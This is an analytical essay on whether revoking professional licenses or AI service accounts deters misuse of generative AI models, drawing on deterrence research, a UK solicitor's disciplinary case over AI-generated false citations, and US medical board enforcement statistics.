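# Revoking credentials and access to enforce rules against AI misuse

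## What can be revoked, by whom, and for what

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code on request, and people can misuse them, for example to draft scam emails. A person who breaks the rules on using such a model can lose a professional credential, such as a license to practice law, or the account they use to access the model. Revocation takes either away permanently or with no end date. A suspension lasts for a set time or until the person meets certain conditions.

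Revocation can stop the sanctioned person from repeating the misuse, which criminologists call incapacitation. It can also deter people from misuse in the first place because they fear the same loss, but deterrence is much harder to demonstrate. Whether revocation deters someone from misusing AI depends a good deal on what they have to lose and who can take it away.

### How people reach a model

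Most people use a model through an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The model runs on computers that the company controls, and the user signs in to an account, which records who may use the service and who pays for it. Software developers usually go through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account.

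People often use an AI company's models through another business. OpenAI lets business customers offer the public applications built on its models, so many people use an OpenAI model without having an OpenAI account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies both to direct customers and to people who use its models through cloud providers, authorized resellers and other firms' products. Since November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required any platform to get the company's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

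Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download and run. Users of these open-weight models need no account, so the developer has none to close. Safeguards built into the software are also weak. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) noted that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed models. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to the summary of the report's 2026 edition in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

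### Three kinds of misuse

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", excluding accidents and incompetence. Regulators and AI companies also revoke licenses and accounts for careless professional work and for breaches of a company's terms that hurt nobody, so a wider definition of misuse includes these too.

Deliberate harm is the easiest kind of misuse to recognize. For example, a fraudster might use a model to write messages that appear to come from each victim's bank, or a hacker might use it to write malware. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit both uses.

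A person can break a provider's rules without harming anyone, for example by asking ChatGPT for a soup recipe from a country where OpenAI does not offer its service. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend an account for access from such a place. Even a traveler who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in. The company may still have good legal or commercial reasons for the rule.

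Licenses are relevant when professionals use AI carelessly. Language models sometimes invent facts, including court decisions, and a lawyer who does not check may put them in front of a judge. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd and Abhishek Kumar* (2026) describes a similar failure. Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to work in England and Wales, was defending himself in a disciplinary case over a criminal conviction. In March 2026 he filed a written defense, drafted with AI, that gave wrong citations and relied on real cases for propositions they did not support. Opposing counsel noticed, and the regulator wrote to Kumar on April 8, pointing to a 2025 High Court judgment, *Ayinde v Haringey*, under which lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. Kumar replied the next day with an apology and corrections, which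 he had also drafted with AI and which contained new errors.

The regulator never alleged that Kumar was dishonest, so Anderljung and Hazell's definition would exclude his conduct, but he still lost his registration. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal reached that result by applying the old duty not to mislead a court, without needing a special rule about AI. It remarked that the same issue could arise with an ordinary search engine, or with a colleague's work for which the solicitor was responsible.

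AI companies also have rules that relate to careless work. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal or medical advice that a customer produces with its models before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must be licensed if the law requires a license for the activity. OpenAI bars customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Both companies therefore rely partly on the licensing system.

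### A license, a certification and an account

A license is legal permission, from a state or its regulator, to practice a profession. For American physicians, each state's medical board decides whether to revoke it. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, a board usually investigates a complaint, holds a hearing, and then issues an order, which may be as mild as a compulsory training course. A physician whose license is revoked can no longer practice in that state or territory. Boards normally act only at the end of this process, but they can suspend a physician at once when patients face immediate harm.

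The standard of proof a regulator must meet varies by profession and place. The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), a model for the states' own rules on disciplining lawyers, requires "clear and convincing evidence". That is more than the usual civil standard, which is that a claim is more likely true than not, and less than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The disciplinary authority bears the burden of proof, but a lawyer who later seeks reinstatement must bear it themselves. The accused lawyer has a right to notice of the charges, to counsel, to cross-examine witnesses and to appeal. American physicians have had less protection, since about three-quarters of the states applied the ordinary civil standard to them in the mid-2000s.

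The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which heard Kumar's case in England, also uses the civil standard of proof. It is a statutory body separate from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which investigates and prosecutes. An error alone is not misconduct. The tribunal asks whether competent and reputable solicitors would think the conduct serious enough to be misconduct, and it decided that Kumar's merely typographical mistakes in citations were not. The repetition after a warning weighed most heavily against him. Kumar had no disciplinary record and asked for a suspension, but the three-member panel struck him off the register of foreign lawyers. It said it would have imposed the same sanction for the conviction alone or for the AI errors alone. It quoted an older judgment on one purpose of such a penalty, "to deter any other solicitor tempted to act in the same way".

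A certification is weaker than a license. It is a title that a private body grants, such as the Chartered Financial Analyst designation, which the CFA Institute awards to investment professionals. The same body decides whether to withdraw the title, following its own rules of proof and procedure, which differ from one title to the next. An analyst who loses the designation can no longer use it and may lose a job that required it, but can still work in finance with whatever license the law requires for the job. The loss damages the analyst's reputation, and how badly depends on how much employers and clients value the title.

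Access to a model rests on a contract, and the provider decides whether the user has broken it. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access "if we suspect" a violation of its policy. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual users outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, the company may act if it determines that a user broke the rules or that their use could cause harm. Neither wording requires anything close to clear and convincing evidence. Users typically get to respond after the company has acted. OpenAI, for example, notifies them of a deactivation by email and lets them appeal through a link or a form. If the appeal fails, they can generally go to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, but they stand to recover little money because the same terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's payments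 over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

An account ban blocks a person from one company's service but not from its competitors'. Within that service, the ban is meant to apply to the person, whichever account they use. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new account, an existing account or someone else's help. To enforce this, a company has to recognize the person when they return, and an email address is weak evidence of who someone is.

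This is one reason for interest in know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider identifies customers before serving them. The provider then monitors for suspicious use.

### Revocation among the other responses

The distinction between measures that prevent AI misuse and measures that respond to it comes from a 2023 paper by Anderljung and Hazell at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They break misuse into a sequence called the Misuse Chain, in which somebody acquires the capabilities they need, uses them, and causes harm by some route, after which society can respond. At the capability stage, a developer can filter what the model will produce or control who may use it. Once the misuse is under way, others can limit the damage, for example by labeling fake images or slowing their spread. The response stage includes punishing the culprit and changing the rules.

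Model refusals belong to the capability stage. A refusal blocks an output but has no other consequence for the user, and Anthropic states that running into one is not in itself a violation. Prosecution and civil suits belong to the response stage. Anderljung and Hazell mention US penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaking into computer networks, and OpenAI exempts requests for a court order to stop abuse of its services from its arbitration clause.

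Anderljung and Hazell put loss of access at the capability stage, next to KYC, which they suggested AI developers could use to check customers against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists. They discuss sanctions separately, as something that discourages misuse. This is a sensible way to classify an account ban if the ban is meant to incapacitate the user. But a ban usually comes after the company has detected some misuse, and a user who values the account may well experience it as punishment. Revoking a license is more plainly a sanction, but it also removes a capability, since a struck-off lawyer can no longer act for clients in court, with or without AI. Both measures can therefore remove a capability and discourage misuse, so a company or regulator can point to the prevention they achieve without having shown that they deter anyone.

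Anderljung and Hazell also offer a way to judge whether a restriction is worth its cost to legitimate users. They multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

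If the value ratio times the targetedness ratio is above 1, the harm a restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. To take invented numbers, suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. If the company's bans catch 60% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses, and stop everything they catch, the targetedness ratio is 60. The product is 30, so the bans appear to prevent 30 times as much harm as they destroy value.

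If nine in ten of the banned misusers return and continue their misuse, while the people banned by mistake stay away, the average effect on misuse drops to a tenth and the product falls to 3. The bans still pass the test but lose most of their advantage, even though the detection system is as accurate as before.

### A solicitor and an anonymous user

Tahir Mohammed, an immigration solicitor in Britain, drafted an application for permission to appeal that cited irrelevant and non-existent cases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false case citations* (2026), Mohammed admitted putting emails that explained Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them, and reported himself to the regulator. The Law Society Gazette reported that false citations have become so common that lawyers seeking judicial review must now sign a statement that the authorities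 they cite exist.

Suppose someone without a license uses a ChatGPT account in a made-up name to draft the same application, with the same false citations, for a stranger on an internet forum. The stranger files it. The model and the carelessness are the same, and the judge wastes just as much time looking for the cases.

The solicitor faces an investigation and, at worst, the end of a legal career. The anonymous drafter has no license and can lose only the account. OpenAI would probably never find out about the error, because an invented citation looks much like a real one in a chat log. The error comes to light in court, and the court can identify the solicitor but not the person who helped the stranger.

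If the misuse were phishing emails instead, the company would be the one more likely to notice, and it could close both accounts. The anonymous user could then try to sign up again. The solicitor would also risk losing their place on the register, a much larger loss than the account, if anyone connected the account with the name listed there.

Professionals can lose their livelihoods for an act that would have little consequence for someone else. The usual defense of this seeming unfairness is that professionals enjoy a privileged and trusted position and accept higher standards in return. Kumar tried to avoid those standards by telling the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal that he had not been in practice when he sent the faulty documents and had thought of himself as a member of the public. The panel rejected the argument because he was still on the register.

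## What a threat must satisfy to deter

A solicitor who could be struck off has far more to lose than someone with a throwaway account, but a large possible loss does not deter anyone by itself. A solicitor who feels sure that nobody will check the citations may take the risk, and one who has never heard that language models invent cases will not see any risk to take. The argument that revocation deters misuse needs at least five premises:

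1. Somebody notices the misuse and ties it to a particular person.
2. A sanction follows often enough, and soon enough, to matter.
3. What the person could lose outweighs what the misuse gains them, even allowing for the chance of getting away with it.
4. The person cannot cheaply replace what they lose.
5. The person foresees all this and is choosing to misuse the model, not being careless.

Misuse must be detected before anyone can be punished for it, and unless it is traced to a named person, only the account is at risk. The regulator must also act reliably and quickly. If it rarely acts, most misusers keep their gains, and if it takes years, a professional under investigation can often keep earning in the meantime. Even certain punishment will not deter someone who stands to gain much more than they would lose. For example, a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from an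 account will not give up the scheme to save a $20 subscription.

The threat of revocation is also weaker when credentials are easy to replace, though this is less obvious because the punishment may look severe. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts the case of a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another.

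Friedman and Resnick built a mathematical model of the problem, in which players meet at random and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If all players must keep the same name, the others can punish whoever cheated in the previous round, which sustains cooperation. If new names are free, a cheater can take one and be welcomed as a newcomer. The established players then have to treat every newcomer badly for a while, so that starting again is a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round and new ones take their place, the group loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation to this distrust.

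An entry fee would also make starting again costly, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose an identifier that each person can get only once and that need not reveal their real name. In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) similarly thinks that accountability in online discussion depends less on public naming than on standing that lasts.

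A bigger penalty does not deter a careless lawyer who does not know that a model can invent a case, because that lawyer is not weighing a gain against a loss. Kumar, the struck-off lawyer, repeated his AI errors after a warning, when he knew that somebody was checking. Carelessness seems the simpler explanation, though he may have felt that his criminal conviction left him little to lose.

The threat can still deter some careless people, because their carelessness is a choice made for some gain. A lawyer who knows about invented citations, for example, may skip the check to save an hour. Another argument for punishing honest mistakes, which Friedman and Resnick call "trembles", is that cheats would claim to have made one if the group excused them. But this punishment mainly deters people who would fake a mistake, and does little to prevent genuine ones.

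### Deterring people and stopping them

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on criminal punishment, the criminologist Daniel Nagin distinguishes incapacitation from two kinds of deterrence. In general deterrence, the threat of punishment discourages people from offending. In specific deterrence, being punished discourages a person from offending again.

When a lawyer reads about Kumar and starts checking citations, that is general deterrence. If a company suspends a user for a month and the user then follows the rules for fear of another suspension, that is specific deterrence. A banned scammer who would resume scamming if the company let them back in is incapacitated but not deterred. Permanent revocation leaves less room for specific deterrence than suspension, because someone who can no longer appear in court as a lawyer cannot show there that they have learned to check their citations.

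Deterring people and removing offenders are hard to tell apart in statistics. According to Nagin, studies from the 1960s and 1970s compared American states' crime rates with how often and how long they imprisoned people. A state with more prisoners might have less crime because people feared prison or because more offenders were already in it. Crime rates also influence punishment, so the studies could not separate cause from effect. An AI company that sees fewer scams after a wave of bans has similar difficulty telling whether the bans deterred scammers or only removed them.

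The evidence for specific deterrence is poor, at least for prison. Nagin and colleagues concluded that, compared with sanctions such as probation, imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. This finding may not carry over to account bans, which differ greatly from prison, but it is a reason not to assume that banned users will follow the rules if they return.

Social media platforms are a closer comparison. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots and Humans* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) compares cancer misinformation on Twitter before and after the company began removing accounts, limiting their reach and labeling misleading posts. Most of the measures had lasting effects on bots (accounts that post automatically) but may not have significantly deterred human users.

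Karami and colleagues attribute the result for bots to deterrence, reasoning that developers lose interest when their bots stop reaching people. That may be part of it, but Twitter was also deleting bots at the time, which lowers their number even if no developer feels threatened. The weak result for humans is harder to dismiss. Earlier research is more encouraging, since six of the nine studies of removal that Karami and colleagues list found a significant effect. Only one of the nine looked at human users separately, and it also found a significant effect.

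### Becker's model of offending

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard way of combining the chance of punishment with its size. He assumed that people decide whether to offend much as they decide anything else. They offend if the expected utility (the benefit averaged over the possible outcomes) is higher than they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, differ from other people in their costs and benefits and not in their basic motivation. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as:

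EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, including any enjoyment, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and keeps all of Y otherwise. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive.

Whether the probability or the size of a penalty deters a person more depends on how they feel about risk. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $10,000 both cost $1,000 on average. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare, larger loss more, while someone who enjoys risk will fear the likelier one more. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. He cited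 estimates for seven felonies across the American states, which usually also showed a stronger response to probability.

Catching people is expensive, so the model also implies that the state can save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely, provided offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with a low chance of capture. A professional regulator with few investigators could be tempted to do the same, relying on a few ruined careers to deter everyone else.

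### When the loss outweighs the gain

A simplified version of Becker's model, with money in place of utility, can show when revocation should deter. Let g be what a person gains from misuse beyond what they could earn honestly, p the chance that they lose their license or account, and L what that loss costs them. Misuse then brings in g − p × L on average, and a person who cares only about that average will refrain if:

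g < p × L

The gain g and the probability must cover the same period of misuse. If a scammer sends 1,000 emails before the company closes the account, g is the profit from all 1,000.

The loss a person suffers from a revocation, L, is often smaller than the value of the revoked license or account, V. They can do without it and lose V, or they can pay the price of a replacement, R, and also bear the loss from the interruption, I, such as the time they spend setting up again. They will choose the option with the smaller loss, so L is the smaller of V and R + I.

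The following three cases use invented numbers. In the first, a license holder has a 1% chance of losing a license worth $1,000,000 over the rest of their career. In the second, a user has a 90% chance of losing an anonymous account worth $5,000 to them, but can replace it for $1 and time worth $50. In the third, a user has a 50% chance of losing an account also worth $5,000 to them, and cannot get another because the provider has tied the account to their identity.

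| | License | Anonymous account | Identity-bound account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (V) | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Replacement and interruption (R + I) | Impossible | $51 | Impossible |
| Loss (L) | $1,000,000 | $51 | $5,000 |
| Chance of loss (p) | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| **Expected cost (p × L)** | **$10,000** | **$46** | **$2,500** |
| Expected cost if p halves | $5,000 | $23 | $1,250 |
| Expected cost if R + I is $1,000 | $10 | $900 | $500 |

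The anonymous user is the most likely of the three to be caught and has the least reason to care. Even if the company caught every misuser, the expected cost would rise only from $46 to $51. Better detection would stop misuse sooner but would hardly add to the threat. Raising the total cost of a replacement to $1,000 would bring the expected cost to $900.

An identity-bound account is a weaker deterrent if users can get around the identity check. If a false identity made a new account available for $1,000 in all, the user's expected cost would fall from $2,500 to $500, even if the company caught people just as often. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the actual price of fake verification. Raising the cost of a replacement account beyond $5,000 adds no further deterrence, because the user would rather do without one.

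Losing the license has the largest expected cost, even though it is the least likely loss, because the holder cannot buy another. If the holder could buy a convincing forgery for $1,000, the expected cost would fall to $10. The result also depends heavily on the 1% chance of loss, which is illustrative and not any regulator's actual rate. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $100, roughly what a lawyer might save by not checking a few citations.

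### Certainty and severity

Research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of a loss than to its size, whereas in this formula doubling either has the same effect. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

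Much of the evidence on severity comes from sudden changes in the penalty for the same crime. In Florida, young offenders face adult courts, and usually much harsher sentences, from the age of 18. Lee and McCrary, whose work Nagin reviews, found that offending dropped at that birthday, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, people with two strikes faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with one.

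Studies of police patrols provide much of the evidence on certainty. In a randomized experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls reporting crime fell by 6% to 13%. Crime around the Mall in Washington, DC, also fell during terrorism alerts, when the city sent in more police for reasons unrelated to local crime.

The findings on severity may not carry over to revocation, because they mostly concern making long prison sentences longer. They do not imply that a $46 loss deters as well as a $10,000 one. Nagin makes a related point about a randomized trial in which courts threatened to jail people briefly if they did not pay their fines. The threat worked very well, and jail was nearly certain for those who did not pay, but jail is also a serious penalty. A certain penalty deters only if it is unpleasant enough, and losing an easily replaced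 account is not.

Nagin also attributes most of policing's deterrent effect to officers whose presence stops people from offending. He found little evidence that investigating crimes afterwards deters much. A professional regulator usually acts after the offence, and users mostly can't see an AI company's monitoring. The effect of policing also depends on the type of crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but the effect on fraud was smaller. Much deliberate misuse of AI looks more like fraud than robbery.

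The chance of punishment also has several parts. The 1% in the license example could arise if somebody notices one misuse in five, half of those cases reach the regulator, half of the cases that reach the regulator lead to a finding of misconduct, and a fifth of the findings end in revocation. Doubling any one of these would double p, but Nagin sees no reason why each should have the same deterrent effect. Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters is about the chance of getting caught. It therefore gives more support to finding misuse more often than to revoking more of the licenses of people whom regulators already catch.

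There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. Nagin points out that a rational person might want to get a prison sentence over with, but would always prefer to pay a fine later. Losing a license is more like a fine in this respect, because the holder keeps earning income for every month it is delayed.

Corporate crime is closer to professional misconduct, but research on it has found weaker results. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) identified 265 eligible studies of measures against offending by companies and their staff. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few effects were statistically significant, and the less rigorous studies were more likely to find an effect. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies,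 and even that effect was inconsistent.

The result for regulatory policy loosely fits Nagin's conclusion, because regulatory policy includes inspections, which make detection more likely. But it also includes other things, such as an agency's budget. The results for punishment may be weak partly because the punishments were weak. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and fines that are often smaller than the harm they caused. These results do not show that revocation would fail to deter if it were likely and severe.

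### Perceived risk and norms

The main objection to this arithmetic is that people do not know p, so they act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Many would not misuse a model even if the risk were zero, because they think it is wrong. *How to Punish a Corporation*, an article from New York University, reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of being caught and punished. A user who has never heard of anyone losing an account may not consider the possibility, while a lawyer who has read a dozen headlines about fake citations may overestimate the risk and double-check everything.

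Becker's model can accommodate much of this. Becker did not assume perfect knowledge, and he allowed the number of offenses to depend on other influences, including how law-abiding people are. The perceived chance of punishment can replace the real one without otherwise changing the formula. Publicity then matters, because a ban that nobody hears about can incapacitate a user but cannot deter anyone else. In surveys that Nagin reviews, people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. But changes in perception do not always change behavior. In a study by Hjalmarsson, young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when the law began treating them as adults, with no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

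Norms can affect whether misuse seems worthwhile, because guilt reduces what a person gains from it and disgrace adds to what they lose if they are caught. Nagin thinks that the disapproval of friends and family, together with the loss of social and economic standing, may harm an offender far more than the official penalty does. A named lawyer can suffer these losses from a public finding of misconduct even without losing their license, while an anonymous user escapes nearly all of them.

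This reply makes the model more realistic but harder to test. If a researcher can explain any behavior by supposing that the person felt guilty or misjudged the odds, few observations could contradict the formula. It is still useful for comparing threats, such as seeing why a $1 replacement account undermines a ban. But a low rate of misuse among licensed professionals would not show that the threat of losing their licenses deterred them, since many might have behaved just as well without it.

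## How often professional bodies take away a license

The license holder in the invented example had a 1% chance of losing the license for misusing a model. No regulator publishes a real figure for this chance, because nobody knows how much misconduct goes unnoticed. Regulators do publish how many licenses they take away. Between 2021 and 2023, American medical boards took serious action against about one license in 1,200 each year. In California, a case that reaches the state's lawyers takes about three years, so any punishment comes long after the misconduct. The low rate of serious action could mean that much misconduct goes unpunished, or that few physicians do anything wrong.

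### From complaint to revocation

California's medical board has more licensees than any other and publishes figures for each stage of its work. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives these counts for the year to June 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 |
| Complaints sent to investigation | 1,012 |
| Cases sent to the Attorney General | 445 |
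| Formal accusations filed | 239 |
| Licenses surrendered | 88 |
| Licenses revoked | 38 |

The rows count events in a single year. A case that ends in revocation usually began in an earlier year, so the rows do not track the same set of complaints from start to finish.

Members of the public made 6,265 of the complaints. Other licensees and professional societies made only 109, although they are probably best placed to recognize bad medicine. Hospitals, insurers and others legally required to report certain events made another 727.

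A complaint unit first screens every complaint. It collects medical records and, when the complaint is about the quality of care, asks a medical consultant to review them. Most complaints end at this stage. The Medical Board of California's *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) lists the reasons for the 7,584 closures that year. The board closed about half of these complaints because the matter was outside its jurisdiction, broke no rule or duplicated another complaint. It closed another 45% because it lacked evidence or the complainant never replied, so some of those physicians may have done what the complaint alleged.

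The board's own staff then investigate some cases, such as those that follow a criminal conviction, and a unit of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs investigates most of the rest. If the evidence looks strong enough, the case goes to the Attorney General's office, which can decline it or file a formal charge, called an accusation. The physician may then surrender the license, settle for a lesser penalty or contest the charge at a hearing. The board makes the final decision, which a court can change.

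The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) shows how long each stage of enforcement took in the year to June 2026. Screening a complaint took 162 days on average, though half were screened within 43 days. An investigation took 356 days if the board's own staff did it and 549 if the department did. The Attorney General's office took 99 days to file charges, and the case then lasted another 349. Cases that went through both the board and the Attorney General's office took 1,131 days on average, or 3.1 years. That is down from 3.7 years in 2022–23, but the improvement may not last, because complaints rose by 24% in the latest year and the number waiting in the complaint unit rose by 72%.

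The board can also get a physician suspended while the case continues. It obtained 56 such orders in 2024–25, half of them for physicians who were ill or were abusing drugs or alcohol. Suspending these physicians protects patients, but the threat of suspension does not prevent illness.

Revocations and surrenders totaled 126, or 1.3% of the year's complaints. This is close to the 1% in the invented example, but it is a rate per complaint, not per offense. Many complaints are unfounded, and much misconduct never leads to a complaint.

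How often physicians lost their licenses also varied with the type of misconduct. Of the 136 physicians disciplined for gross negligence or incompetence, 44 lost their licenses through revocation or surrender, compared with 7 of the 11 disciplined for fraud. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense if the board thinks careless physicians are easier to retrain than dishonest ones. A professional who forgets to check a model's output would probably resemble the careless physician more, and would be more likely to get probation or a reprimand.

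### Serious actions across the states

The best-known comparison of state medical boards comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticized them. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) counted the actions that 64 boards had reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. They called an action serious if it clearly affected the physician's ability to practice, including revocations, suspensions, restrictions, refusals to renew a license, and surrenders during an investigation.

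The count excludes probation. Oshel and Steinbrook argue that boards cannot enforce most of its conditions, such as having a chaperone present at pelvic exams, and that these conditions often make little difference to the physician's practice. Excluding probation makes the count much smaller. In 2024–25, California put 122 physicians on ordinary probation, almost as many as lost their licenses. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how often physicians have to stop or limit their work, but fear of probation might still make physicians behave better.

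By this definition, the boards took 1,196 serious actions in 2023, a fifth fewer than the 1,493 in 2019. The average annual rate fell from 0.92 per 1,000 licensees in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023, partly because the number of licensees grew. The pandemic may have reduced complaints or slowed the boards down, but Oshel and Steinbrook could not isolate its effect.

The rate is also less exact than its two decimal places suggest. It counts each state's licenses separately, so a physician licensed in three states is counted three times. More than 28,000 of California's 155,000 licensees have addresses outside the state. One offense can also lead to actions in several states, because boards discipline their licensees for conduct that other boards have already punished.

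Public Citizen's count may also miss some serious actions. California's board recorded 125 revocations and surrenders in the year to June 2024, while Public Citizen counted 94 serious actions of every kind in the calendar year 2023. The six-month difference between the periods probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Forty-four of the 125 followed a violation of probation, and Oshel and Steinbrook leave out reports that revise an earlier action. They expected this to matter only in rare cases, but it may matter more in California.

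Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* describes an academic study that found higher rates using the same federal database for 2010 to 2014. John Harris and Elena Byhoff of the University of Michigan estimated 3.75 disciplinary actions of all kinds per 1,000 physicians a year, of which 1.15 were serious. The rest, more than two-thirds, were milder actions such as small fines or compulsory monitoring. The fall from 1.15 to Public Citizen's 0.81 overstates any increase in leniency, because Harris and Byhoff divided by the physicians practicing in each state, while Public Citizen divided by licenses, which are more numerous.

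Both studies found large differences between states. Public Citizen found that Ohio took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licensees a year in 2021–2023, almost eleven times the rate in neighboring Indiana (0.17). Harris and Byhoff's highest rate was only about four times their lowest. One likely reason is that they adjusted for reliability, which pulls a state's rate toward the average when the rate is based on few cases. Public Citizen instead averaged three years and left boards with fewer than 5,000 licensees out of its ranking.

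Pennsylvania's board for M.D.s, which licenses almost 56,000 physicians, reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The state's separate board for osteopathic physicians reported 12, 5 and none in the same years. The federal database confirmed the M.D. board's zero and listed Pennsylvania's boards as complying with their duty to report. Even so, a change in how the state handled or reported cases is a much more plausible explanation than misconduct vanishing from both branches of the profession at once.

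Public Citizen's next ranking, for 2023 to 2025, came out in November 2026. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reports that Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates of serious actions, Indiana had the lowest and Georgia was next to last. Georgia averaged 13.3 serious actions a year for about 55,000 physicians, or 0.24 per 1,000. Pennsylvania therefore had a higher rate than Georgia over the three years, so its boards must have resumed serious actions or reported old ones late.

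Alaska's first place is not very impressive, because about three more serious actions a year moved it up from 15th in the previous ranking, when it took five a year. Georgia would have to increase its actions by 500% to match Alaska's new rate, which implies that Alaska took about eight a year in the new ranking.

### The chance of punishment per offense

A rate per licensee is not the chance of punishment that matters for deterrence. Let r be the number of serious actions per physician a year, m the number of offenses per physician a year, and p the chance that an offense leads to a serious action. Then:

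r = m × p

The boards' figures give r, but p also depends on m, the rate of offenses, which nobody has measured. As a result, r alone can't show whether a board catches nearly all offenders or almost none. With r at 0.81 per 1,000, p would be 81% if there were one offense a year for every 1,000 physicians, 8% if there were ten, and less than 1% if there were 100.

Data on harm to patients can narrow this range a little. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. The study estimated that 59,000 hospital patients suffered preventable harm in one month of 2008, and that nearly half of these cases involved substandard care. That rate implies over 300,000 cases involving substandard care a year among these patients alone, compared with about 1,245 serious actions a year against all physicians in 2021–2023. If each case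 were an offense by one physician, p would be well below 1%.

Most of them were surely not offenses, since a delayed diagnosis may be an honest mistake or the fault of an understaffed ward. But the comparison shows how small p becomes if "offense" includes every careless act.

The chance of punishment is much higher once somebody has identified a physician as dangerous. Hospitals can restrict or withdraw a physician's clinical privileges, which are permission to treat patients there. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 physicians who had lost their privileges or had them restricted for more than 30 days. Licensing boards had taken some action, including reprimands, against 51.8% of them, and against 54.1% of the 933 whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety.

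This is probably the most damaging evidence against the boards, because other physicians had already reviewed these cases and acted, so the boards cannot claim that nobody had noticed. A hospital may have had reasons that would not justify action against a license, but it is hard to believe that this was true for nearly half of the physicians it considered an immediate threat. The evidence also gives a rough upper limit on p. If only about half of these physicians ever faced any board action, the chance that an ordinary offense ends in revocation must be far lower.

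Malpractice payments are weaker evidence. By the end of 2023, 9,837 physicians had five or more payments on record since 1990, and three-quarters of them had never faced any board action. But payments depend heavily on the kind of work a physician does. In 2024–25, California had 14 reports of malpractice settlements in neurological surgery, which has 761 certified specialists in the state, and 3 in psychiatry, which has 10,760. Neurosurgeons are unlikely to be some 60 times as negligent as psychiatrists, but their mistakes do more damage, which gives their patients more reason to sue.

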